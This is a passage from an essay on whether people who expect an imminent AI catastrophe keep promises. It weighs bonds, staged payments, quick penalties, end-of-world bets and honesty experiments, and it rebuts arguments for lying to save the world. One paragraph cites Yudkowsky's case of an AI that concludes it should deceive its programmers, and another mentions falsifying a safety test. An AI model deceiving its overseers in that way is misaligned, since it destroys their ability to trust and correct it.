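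Faced with the same short future, some models defected and others cooperated, which counts against the idea that every AI will stop cooperating as soon as cooperation no longer benefits it. But the cooperative models may have played badly. Human participants in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues also cooperated with a computer when it was against their interest, and that doesn't show they would keep a promise that was against their interest. The models were also small, newer ones have far surpassed them, and they were playing for points in a game that their training data discusses at length. A better experiment would use a model that can show it understands that defecting would benefit it, and would have it make a promise before the last round.

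## Arrangements that hold without a long future

A person with no future benefits to protect may still keep a promise if an arrangement penalizes breaking it or leaves little to gain from doing so. Premise 4 of the argument, that nothing but future benefits holds people back, rules out such arrangements. But many of them also depend on future benefits, so they can fail for the same reason trust does.

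### Bonds and hostages

A tenant who has paid a deposit takes better care of the flat, and the landlord has less need to inspect it. *Performance Bonds for Bankers* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2016) uses this comparison to suggest that bankers should post bonds against misconduct.

Game theorists also call such a stake a hostage. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) retells the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free her prisoner but fears that he will go to the police. He can reassure her by confessing to a crime of his own, or by committing one in front of her, so that she could expose him if he talked. In Raub's model, a person who gains T by abusing trust and R by honouring it will honour it if he would otherwise lose a hostage worth more than T − R. This holds even if the two people deal only once.

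The remaining-months rule weighs the gain from betrayal against the trust a person has left to lose. Someone certain of catastrophe at month 24 has 24r to lose, so her partners need her to have another 76r at stake to deter her from a betrayal worth 100r. If r is $5,000, the extra stake is $380,000.

The stake can also take the form of pay. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, use a two-period model to look for wages that deter officials from taking bribes, given the size of the bribe and the chance of catching the official. The government can recover the cost of high wages by charging an entrance fee. For someone with 24 months left, an employer would have to raise the monthly benefit from r to about 4.2r to put 100r at stake.

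Whether a deposit restrains a believer depends on when she gets it back. Suppose she gets it back at month 60. If she is certain of extinction at month 24, she already counts the money as lost, so no deposit is large enough to restrain her. If she sees a 90% chance of extinction then, she expects about 46 more months of trust and needs another 54r at stake, but she values a dollar at month 60 at only ten cents. The deposit would have to be about 540r, more than twice what trust would bring her in 240 months. Pensions have the same weakness. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) considers them as a stake for police officers, but losing a pension means little to an officer who expects everyone to die before he retires.

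A partner also learns nothing about a believer's honesty from her willingness to post a late deposit, because an honest believer gives up exactly as much by posting it as a dishonest one.

The loss must therefore come before the expected end. Returning the deposit early only partly solves the problem, because the stake has to grow as the end approaches. With m months left, the stake must be worth (100 − m)r, which is 76r now and 99r in the last month. If she gets the money back at month 20, only the value of four more months of trust restrains her afterwards, but if she gets it back at month 24, she has no time to spend it. A stake that she values until the last day works better. For someone trying to prevent the catastrophe, that might be control of a project she thinks could help.

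A deposit also requires trust in whoever holds it. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) ask why employers so rarely demand bonds from new staff. One possible reason is that an employer could falsely accuse a worker of shirking and keep the money. Even if forfeited bonds went to charity, the employer could threaten to declare a bond forfeited unless the worker accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this risk explains why most employers don't demand bonds, and put more weight on legal limits on penalties and on the damage to morale. The temptation to cheat is much stronger if the holder expects the world to end before the worker could sue.

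Each side can hold something of the other's as security. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes this kind of exchange as a way to safeguard a business relationship. Two AI companies could each place some of their computing hardware under the other's control. But a later summary of the paper includes the objection that a holder will return or destroy what it holds depending on what suits it at the time. A company about to win the race might keep its rival's hardware.

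Wright (2019) proposes that companies issue "corporate malfeasance bonds" to commit themselves to lawful and ethical conduct. An AI company could post one against its safety promises, but the bond would have to be very large. If Anthropic could gain a tenth of its April 2026 valuation of $800 billion by breaking a promise, the bond plus the goodwill it would lose would have to exceed $80 billion to deter it.

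### Exchange in small steps

Partners can also reduce what a betrayer gains. Suppose a funder offers a researcher $500,000 upfront for two years' work, and the researcher is certain that a catastrophe will come at month 24. If he took the money and did nothing, he would gain $500,000 and lose trust worth $120,000 to him, so a selfish researcher would do that. If the funder instead pays about $21,000 a month and checks the work before each payment, the researcher can gain only $21,000 by stopping, and he loses $5,000 of trust for each month left. He then has reason to keep working until about four months before the catastrophe.

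The funder can cover those months too by shrinking the payments steadily, from $40,000 in the first month to about $1,700 in the last. Each payment is then worth only a third as much as the trust he would lose by pocketing it. People often build trust by starting with small sums and raising them as a partner proves reliable. But if the partner expects an end, he then receives the largest sum when he has least to lose.

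This arrangement doesn't depend on any benefit after the catastrophe, so it works even for someone certain of extinction, as long as the funder keeps dealing with him until then. It fails for things that nobody can hand over in pieces, such as a secret or a vote. Two AI companies could slow down in steps, each delaying its work by a week after checking that the other did the same. A company that cheated would usually gain only a week's lead, but that lead might be decisive if AGI arrived that week.

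### Verification and quick penalties

Bonds and small steps both depend on someone noticing a betrayal. The table shows how the chance of discovery changes the stake needed to deter a betrayal worth 100r, again for someone certain of catastrophe at month 24. It assumes that losing the stake hurts equally whenever it happens.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Chance of discovery by month 24 | Months of trust the betrayer expects to lose | Extra stake needed |
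|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 3 | 454r |
| 3% | 52% | 7 | 179r |
| 10% | 92% | 16 | 92r |
| 20% | Over 99% | 20 | 80r |
| Immediate discovery | 100% | 24 | 76r |

In the model that Dickens and colleagues use, the bond a worker stands to lose must be at least the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection, so in theory an employer could demand huge bonds and check almost nobody. In practice, employers check heavily instead of demanding huge bonds. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and a survey reported in 1987 found that businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security. Some checking is too expensive, though. Employers could have saved up to $3 billion a year by reclaiming the frequent-flyer miles that staff earned on business trips, but most large companies had given up trying because it cost more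 than it was worth.

For someone who expects an imminent catastrophe, the speed of a penalty matters more than its severity. Someone certain of extinction at month 24 would expect to lose only four months of freedom to a 25-year prison sentence that begins at month 20, but 21 months of work to a court order that stops her project in month 3. Outside evaluators, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI admitted after their September 2026 pledges, can reveal a breach sooner, but customers, courts or governments still have to punish it.

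A group can punish quickly by expelling a member. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expelling defectors can sustain cooperation even when the number of rounds is finite. It also finds that the threat can work even when the group wants to stay large and so harms itself by expelling anyone.

The people who enforce the rules may also expect the catastrophe. An inspector who thinks the world has two years left has less reason to refuse a bribe, so Becker and Stigler's problem also arises among the enforcers. An enforcer who doubts the forecast is less likely to be corrupted in this way.

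### Organisations that outlive their members

Most people who retire expect the world to continue after they leave, and organisations can use that expectation to sustain cooperation. Suppose an organisation has three members, and each year the longest-serving one leaves and a newcomer joins. A member who works for a year gives up 1 unit and produces a benefit of 0.6 units for each of the three, herself included. If the organisation lasted only one year, nobody would work, since each member would give up 1 unit to gain 0.6.

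Now suppose that by custom the two junior members work and the senior one does not work in her last year. If a junior member ever shirks, everybody stops working for good. Two people's work brings each member 1.2, so the juniors keep 0.2 after subtracting their effort and the senior keeps 1.2. A member in her second year expects 1.4 over two years if she works. If she shirks, she gets 0.6 now and nothing next year. She therefore works, though her career is nearly over, because the junior members will then work during her last year.

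Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people cooperate more in organizations with overlapping memberships than they would in a single encounter, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. According to Messner and Polborn (2003), in *Cooperation in Stochastic OLG games*, his result allows almost complete cooperation if the institution lasts forever.

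An expected catastrophe removes that condition. If everyone knows that the world will end this December, neither junior member has a next year to work for. Everyone can foresee this a year earlier, so cooperation fails then too and, by backward induction, in every earlier year. If the end is possible but not certain, the newcomer is the first to stop working, because her easy year is furthest away. In this example, she works only if the organisation has at least a 50% chance of surviving each further year.

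Experiments offer little evidence that overlapping generations help sustain cooperation, even when no catastrophe is in sight. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), players failed to exploit the overlap. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared pairs in which one member left at a time with pairs in which both left together, and found "at best weak support" for the idea that overlap helps. Newcomers responded to what had happened before they joined, but too little to raise cooperation substantially.

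An organisation's name can also carry a reputation. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, considers sellers who each trade for only one period. A seller earns 1 by honouring a customer's trust and 2 by abusing it. She buys a firm's name for p and can resell it for the same price if she has never abused a customer's trust. Cheating therefore earns her 1 more but loses her the resale price, so she is honest if p is more than 1.

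Suppose, though, that there is only a chance δ that anyone will be around to buy the name. She stays honest if δp is at least 1, and she will buy the name at price p only if p is at most 1/(1 − δ). Both can hold only if δ is at least one half. A seller who never retired would need the same chance of another period to stay honest, so selling the name fully makes up for the seller's own exit but not for the risk that the world ends. Itoh's *A Retrospective* (2016) likewise notes that the firm must be long-lived in Kreps's theory.

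A believer surrounded by sceptics still has an incentive to protect his reputation, because they will pay for a future he does not believe in. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that when owners can sell a trademark, successful firms collect the full value of their reputation at the sale. A believer who plans to sell at month 20 therefore has good reason to protect the name until then, and after the sale he can no longer abuse it. Shares in an AI company work similarly. If sceptical investors expect decades of profit, a scandal lowers the share price immediately, and staff who own shares lose money while they can still use it. If most investors came to expect the end, the price would no longer reflect those decades of profit.

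### Betting on the end of the world

Believers and sceptics can also bet against each other. An ordinary bet on the end of the world is useless to the believer, who can't collect if she wins. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution by the economist Garett Jones, in which the sceptic pays first and the believer repays only if the world survives.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) announced a bet in January 2017 between Yudkowsky and Caplan, an economist with a perfect record in public bets. Under its terms, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 before 1 February 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone deliberately and successfully uses an AI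 under their control to end the world. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir must pay if he or she inherited more than $200 from him.

Yudkowsky receives $100 and must repay $200 if AI has not ended the world by the deadline. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if he sees a 50% chance that AI will end the world by then. If he discounts later money by 2% a year, the break-even chance falls to about 35%. But any bank loan at less than about 5.5% a year above inflation would have been cheaper, whatever chance he gave the end of the world, because he would repay neither debt if it came. Caplan describes the bet as mainly about interest rates. It is therefore poor evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thinks the end is.

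Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to an agreed date. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year or more above inflation. In 2024 Colbourn had made a larger bet, in which a sceptic gave €10,000 to PauseAI and he promised €20,000 plus inflation if he or any heir was alive at the end of 2027. He said that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that he wanted to show he was serious. Other sceptics have made standing offers in online discussions among effective altruists, including one to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines.

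Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they would borrow if they took their own view seriously. But the incentive is weak for most of them. Someone who sees a 20% chance that the world will end within four years, and takes a four-year loan at 5% above inflation, expects to repay 97 cents for every dollar, in today's money. Only people nearly certain of the end would gain much by borrowing, and they would be taking money they don't expect to return.

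The sceptic must trust the believer for years. If Caplan sees no risk of catastrophe and could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, his bet with Yudkowsky is worth making only if he is at least 65% sure of repayment. Holding the repayment in a locked account would protect him but defeat the purpose, because a believer who had to set aside $200 to receive $100 would have less to spend before the expected catastrophe. Colbourn had heard that a contract pledging his house would probably be unenforceable. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved.

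One participant in the discussion used endgame reasoning to argue that a believer who was almost certain the world was doomed would be crazy not to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe. He could deal with the damage to his reputation in the unlikely event of survival. Colbourn, who put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, replied that burning shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger.

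A debt of this kind comes due only if the believer was wrong, unlike most promises that fall due at the end. He then has a future again and a reason to protect his reputation. But by then he may have spent the money or moved the catastrophe to a later date, as Camping's followers did.

### How the devices compare

The table ranks the devices by how well each would survive the three kinds of ending, with 1 as the best. The ranking is a judgement based on the arguments and calculations given here.

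| Device | Extinction | Transformation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Verification with quick penalties | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| End-of-world bets | 3 | 4 | Not applicable |
| Bonds and hostages | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisations that outlive their members | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Bonds rank first for an exit because a retired official will still be around to feel the loss of the deposit. In a transformation, a deposit may keep some value, but only if old property rights still hold. End-of-world bets do worse in a transformation than in an extinction because humans may survive and the sceptic may win with no way to make the believer pay. Organisations rank last for extinction and transformation because their value depends on later members or buyers. They rank low for exit because the experiments found little effect.

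Combining small steps with quick checks leaves someone who expects a catastrophe soon with little to gain from breaking trust in any one month. The combination does not protect against a single act that is both secret and decisive, such as falsifying a safety test the day before a company releases a dangerous system.

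## Rules and character that do not depend on a future payoff

Bonds, checks and small steps restrain people who would cheat if they could. Under Premise 4, everyone is like this and has no reason to be honest once there is no later payoff to protect. Researchers have tested this by paying people based on reports that nobody can check.

### Lying when nobody can find out

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. Researchers can't tell whether a single report is true, but they can measure how far a group strays from the truth by comparing its reports with how often each number should come up. A participant who cares only about money would always report the highest number.

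Each group's score ran from 0, if it earned what an honest group would expect, to 1, if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 a point, an honest group would average $3.50 each, a group that always claimed the maximum would average $6, and a group lying at the observed rate would average about $4.10. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference, and people who reported many times lied less, if anything.

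The average does not show how many people lied. It would be the same if 23% always claimed the maximum and everyone else told the truth, or if most people exaggerated a little. Some did lie by less than they could have, since participants rolling a six-sided die reported the second-highest number more often than one time in six, perhaps because they wanted extra money without looking like liars.

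Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people hold back from lying. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Participants exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true result, even though the researchers had tried to assure them that lying would have no material consequences. They lied more when a lucky result was common and therefore believable. Raising the true share of winning draws from 10% to 60% increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points.

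The desire to look honest can still restrain someone who expects a catastrophe next year, because it doesn't require a long future, only an audience. It does little to prevent plausible lies, though. A campaigner who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% but publicly says 40% is unlikely to look like a liar, because many people sincerely say 40%.

These results contradict premise 4 as a claim about people in general. But the participants could gain at most about $50, only for themselves, and they expected life to go on as usual. A lie told to save lives may feel more generous than greedy. Players were also much less honest in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, where most of those who did not know the threshold broke their pledges.

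The remaining-months rule can include a dislike of lying. Suppose a person would refuse any gain worth less than 30 months of trust (30r), even if she had nothing else to lose. With 240 months ahead, her dislike of lying raises the gain needed for betrayal from 240r to 270r. If she becomes 99% sure of a catastrophe at month 24, that gain falls to 56r, compared with 26r for someone who doesn't mind lying. It never falls below 30r, however close the end comes.

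A fixed penalty for lying, however, won't help someone who believes that a lie could save billions of people, because that gain outweighs any penalty. To stay honest, she needs a rule against lying that she won't set aside just because the stakes are high, and a good reason to keep it.

### Distrusting your own conclusion

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) gives a reason to keep rules that does not depend on a future payoff. He imagines an AI whose programmers are still shaping its goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with its goals. He would want it to shut down without reconsidering, since the faulty goals would also distort its reconsideration. He applies the same reasoning to people. If you conclude that you should murder an innocent person who has helped you, you have probably made a mistake.

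Yudkowsky gives two reasons for this. People run on what he calls corrupted hardware, minds prone to mistake their own advantage for the greater good. Some acts are "black swan bets", which may go well several times and then fail disastrously because of something the person never considered. A lie is often one of these, because the liar has to protect it from every fact that might expose it. He writes that people had urged him to lie about the Singularity, the arrival of AI smarter than humans, to win more support, and that none of them had mentioned these risks.

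Suppose 100 people each conclude that an imminent catastrophe justifies a lie. Twenty are right, and their lies do 10 units of good each. The other 80 are wrong, and their lies do 5 units of harm each. If all of them lie, they do 200 units of good and 400 of harm. If they all follow a firm rule against lying, they do neither, so the rule comes out 200 units ahead of case-by-case judgement. Other numbers can reverse the result.

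| People who are right, out of 100 | Good done by each justified lie | Harm done by each mistaken lie | Total if all 100 lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | −200 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | +100 |
| 20 | 30 | 5 | +200 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | −200 |

Lying does more good than harm on average if the share of people who are right is greater than the harm divided by the good plus the harm. In the first row, that is 5/15, or one-third. Nobody has measured the share, but there are reasons to think it is low. The campaigner who would lie to win next month's vote, for example, has to be right about the vote's importance, the lie's effect and the risk of exposure. If each judgement is 60% likely to be right and they are independent, all three are right only 22% of the time.

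Someone who knows that 80% of such conclusions are wrong can allow for this by re-examining her own and lying only if it still seems right. Suppose she then approves 18 of the 20 correct conclusions and 24 of the 80 mistaken ones. Her lies do 180 units of good and 120 of harm, so her judgement does better than the rule by 60. But if she approves 48 of the mistaken conclusions, the harm rises to 240 and the rule does better by 60. With these payoffs, re-examining her conclusions does better than the rule only if she approves correct ones at more than twice the rate of mistaken ones.

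Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this well, because whatever biased their first judgement can also bias the second. He adds that people who rethink their ethics almost always end up more lenient with themselves, whereas honest corrections would sometimes make them stricter. Someone who doesn't share the forecast would be a better judge, but a person planning a lie is unlikely to ask someone like that.

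Yudkowsky also describes a case that troubles him. During the Second World War, a Norwegian saboteur, Knut Haukelid, boarded a ferry carrying heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear programme. When a watchman found the group, Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. The sabotage sank the ferry, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky thinks that Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he can't bring himself to condemn the act. He also doubts that he can endorse rules that hold in every possible situation. His argument thus supports a very strong presumption against grave wrongs. Some people will be right to override it, but few can tell that they are among them.

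### When all seems lost

By April 2022, Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity would almost certainly fail to make powerful AI safe. He still argued for honesty, contrary to what endgame reasoning suggests for someone in his position. He reasoned that even a person who would break an ethical rule to save the world has no reason to break it for a plan that will almost certainly fail. He also thought that humanity would survive only if something unexpectedly went right and people were ready to make use of it. They would then need to believe one another, and earlier lies would make that harder.

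One reader objected that this assumes no unethical plan could work, and said people should adopt one if it offered even about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Yudkowsky's own measure of success strengthens the objection. He told people to judge their efforts by humanity's log odds of survival, a scale on which every doubling of the odds counts equally. Raising the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 counts as much as raising it from one-third to one-half. On that scale, he can't reject a lie merely because it will probably fail, since the honest projects he recommends will probably fail too.

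He therefore has to argue that lies usually lower the odds of survival. Another reader defended him on this ground, arguing that people who estimate such tiny gains are often wrong even about whether the effect is good or bad. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival and the exposure of a lie would cut it to 0.9%, even a 1% risk of exposure cancels a gain of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of exposure precisely enough to be sure a gain this small is real.

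A third reader suspected that some people list possible side effects only until they have an excuse to keep a rule they like. This is a fair criticism, because unforeseen effects can also be good. But there is a reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones, which came up in the discussion of another response to Yudkowsky, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. That response borrows an idea from card games, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. It adds that this doesn't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which would fail.

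Commenters doubted that this warning was enough. Card players can often work out which cards would save them, but nobody knows all the ways people might avert an AI catastrophe, so someone who thinks she has found the last chance may ruin others she hasn't noticed. One commenter pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people driven to desperate acts could do more harm than many others do good. The author replied that such people tend to carry out their plans badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This reply is less reassuring about deception, because misleading a journalist takes far less skill than making nerve gas.

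Despair can also lead people to deceive themselves. They may reason that everyone will die unless a certain plan works, and so decide to act as if it will. A person who does this with three assumptions, each 20% likely to be true, is relying on a situation that has less than a 1% chance of being real. They may then ask others for money or support, sincerely claiming that the plan has good prospects.

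### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Even someone who never misjudged the consequences of a lie might have reason to be honest. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) writes as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. He chooses the option with the best results while pretending that his choice causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would make it. Before breaking a promise, he therefore weighs the disadvantages of the other person having known that he would break it. They would probably not have relied on him in the first place.

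His choice can't actually change what people knew in the past. But he argues that people judge him by their dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, his manner, and their reasoning about what he is likely to do. These sources account for everything they believe about his character, so pretending that they know his character usually leads to about the same decision as adding up the real effects.

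An expected catastrophe weakens some of these effects more than others. A lie does less damage to a person's later reputation when less time remains, but people decide whether to trust him before he lies, so he still loses out if they can tell he would cheat. In the earlier example of a believer who expects the world to end after month 24, a partner who could see that he would cheat in the last month would have lent him nothing in the first.

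Christiano also argues that lies with little chance of discovery are riskier than they look. If the chance is 5% instead of 50%, he expects people to revise their opinion about ten times as much when they find out, partly because they know that most such cheating escapes notice. The expected damage to the liar's reputation is then about the same, since 5% of 100 units equals 50% of 10. This part of the argument does depend on there being a future, since a bad reputation can't hurt anyone after the world ends.

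He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal a secret. He gives promises a lot of weight but does not treat them as absolute. Six years later he still endorsed the post, but thought he had tried too hard to justify ordinary moral norms by their results alone.

That is also the weak point of his approach. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* notes that people more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. They may be similarly wary of someone whose integrity rests on a calculation, since that person might redo it as the end approaches. If so, people gain the most trust from a policy they don't hold for its benefits.

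Christiano also takes into account that people who resemble him tend to make the same choices. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this idea central to what he called superrationality. He argued that two players who know they reason alike should each expect the other to reach the same answer, so both should cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma with no later rounds. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and your partner's choice will match yours with probability m. You can then expect 3m points from cooperating and 5 − 4m from defecting, so cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

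Critics reply that your partner's choice does not depend on yours, even if the two of you are alike, and that whatever your partner does, you score higher by defecting. People are also less alike than the argument requires. When Hofstadter put a single-round dilemma to 20 of his friends, 14 defected.

A more modest version avoids the dispute about cause and resemblance. People who warn about AI see the same forecasts and arguments, so a case for lying that convinces one of them will probably convince others. Suppose 100 groups issue warnings, and a single group that exaggerates gains 5 units of public support and loses 1 in credibility. If the same reasoning leads 50 groups to exaggerate, they gain 250 units, but journalists will probably expose several of them and the public may stop believing all 100. That loss could easily reach 1,000 units. Anyone tempted by a case for lying should ask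 what would happen if everyone it convinced acted on it.

### Character that other people can read

An honest character benefits a person even in a last round if others trust people who have one. The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions such as guilt make cheating unpleasant for people even when it would benefit them, and that others can partly detect these emotions in a person's face, voice and behaviour. Honest people can therefore find one another and make deals that nobody could enforce. In experiments by Frank and his colleagues, students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma.

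Suppose people deal only with those who seem honest, and an honest person seems honest 90% of the time. If a deal is worth 3 to an honest person and 5 to a cheat, the honest person can expect to earn 2.7. The cheat earns less than that only if he passes for honest less than 54% of the time, and skilled swindlers pass more often. Character is also harder to judge from a press release or a research paper, which is how most people encounter AI safety groups.

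Frank's argument explains why being an honest person benefits someone, but a cheat who has already won another person's trust still gains by abusing it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly explain human honour as a product of evolution, and so doubt that an AI would share it. An honest person, however, would hardly consider abusing someone's trust, because she would feel guilty about a lie even if nobody had a month left to punish it.

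### What people owe one another before the end

Many people would say that a lie immediately wrongs the person who hears it. If so, at least one reason for honesty does not depend on how long the future is.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) offers a way to test this in *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would feel profound dismay and come to see many of their projects as less worthwhile. Projects are especially vulnerable if their success may be a long way off or if their value lies in benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions. He also lists much political activism and many efforts to reform institutions.

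Telling someone the truth usually achieves its purpose as soon as she understands it, and she can use it that day. Some honesty serves a distant future, as when a scientist carefully reports a dull negative result so that others can build on it for decades. A coming catastrophe would remove that reason, but the scientist would still owe an accurate answer to a colleague planning next month's experiment.

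Susan Wolf, a philosopher who responded to the lectures, doubted that so much would lose its point. She suggested that people who knew humanity was ending could still find reason to care for and comfort one another. The ArcheAge players who kept sending messages and forming groups until the deletion behaved much like this.

Scheffler admits that guesses about such a strange situation are unreliable. An essay in The Point agrees with him that many projects would lose their meaning, and asks what the last generation could still care about deeply. It contrasts that generation with the passengers of Flight 93, who fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001 and could at least tell themselves that other people's lives still mattered. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe are closer to the passengers, because they still have others to save. Concern for others keeps their work meaningful, but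 it can also tempt them to lie.

People who think lying is wrong usually allow exceptions, and saving everyone's life looks like a good candidate. A campaigner might say that the officials she deceives would thank her if they knew what she knows, but if the facts would persuade them, she can give them the facts, unless there is no time to explain. If there is time, she needs the lie only for officials whom the truth would not persuade, and they would not have agreed to it. Lying to a Gestapo officer who is looking for hidden Jews is different, because he wants the truth in order to kill people, while officials, donors and journalists have done nothing to lose their claim to an honest answer.

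### Breaking rules in the open

These arguments do not require people to obey every law. The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change laws or policies. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from jail in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. A protester who blocks the gate of a data centre and waits for the police has broken the law but deceived nobody. People can see what she did, ask her why and decide whether they agree.

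Openness also makes mistakes less harmful. In the example of the 100 people, suppose all of them protest openly instead of lying. If critics point out the mistaken protests early, the harm from each might fall from 5 units to 2. With 20 people still right and each still doing 10 units of good, the total becomes +40 instead of −200. But opponents can also prepare for a protest they know about. If that cuts the good done by each justified protest to 6 units, the total is −40. Criticism can't reduce the harm of a lie in this way, because a lie works only while people don't know about it.

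Open protest is still a sacrifice for someone who expects a short future. If she thinks the world will end in two years, she may not care about a criminal record, but three months in jail would take an eighth of the time she expects to have left. Her willingness to serve that time is therefore good evidence that she means what she says.

Openness does not excuse harm to other people, so announcing an attack in advance does not justify it. Leaks are harder to judge. An employee of an AI company who breaks a confidentiality agreement to publish an alarming safety test has broken her word to the company in order to tell the public the truth, and other companies may become more reluctant to share such results with their staff. If she publishes under her own name, the company can answer her and the courts can judge her. An anonymous leak may be just as accurate, but readers have to assess it without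 knowing who chose the documents or what that person left out.
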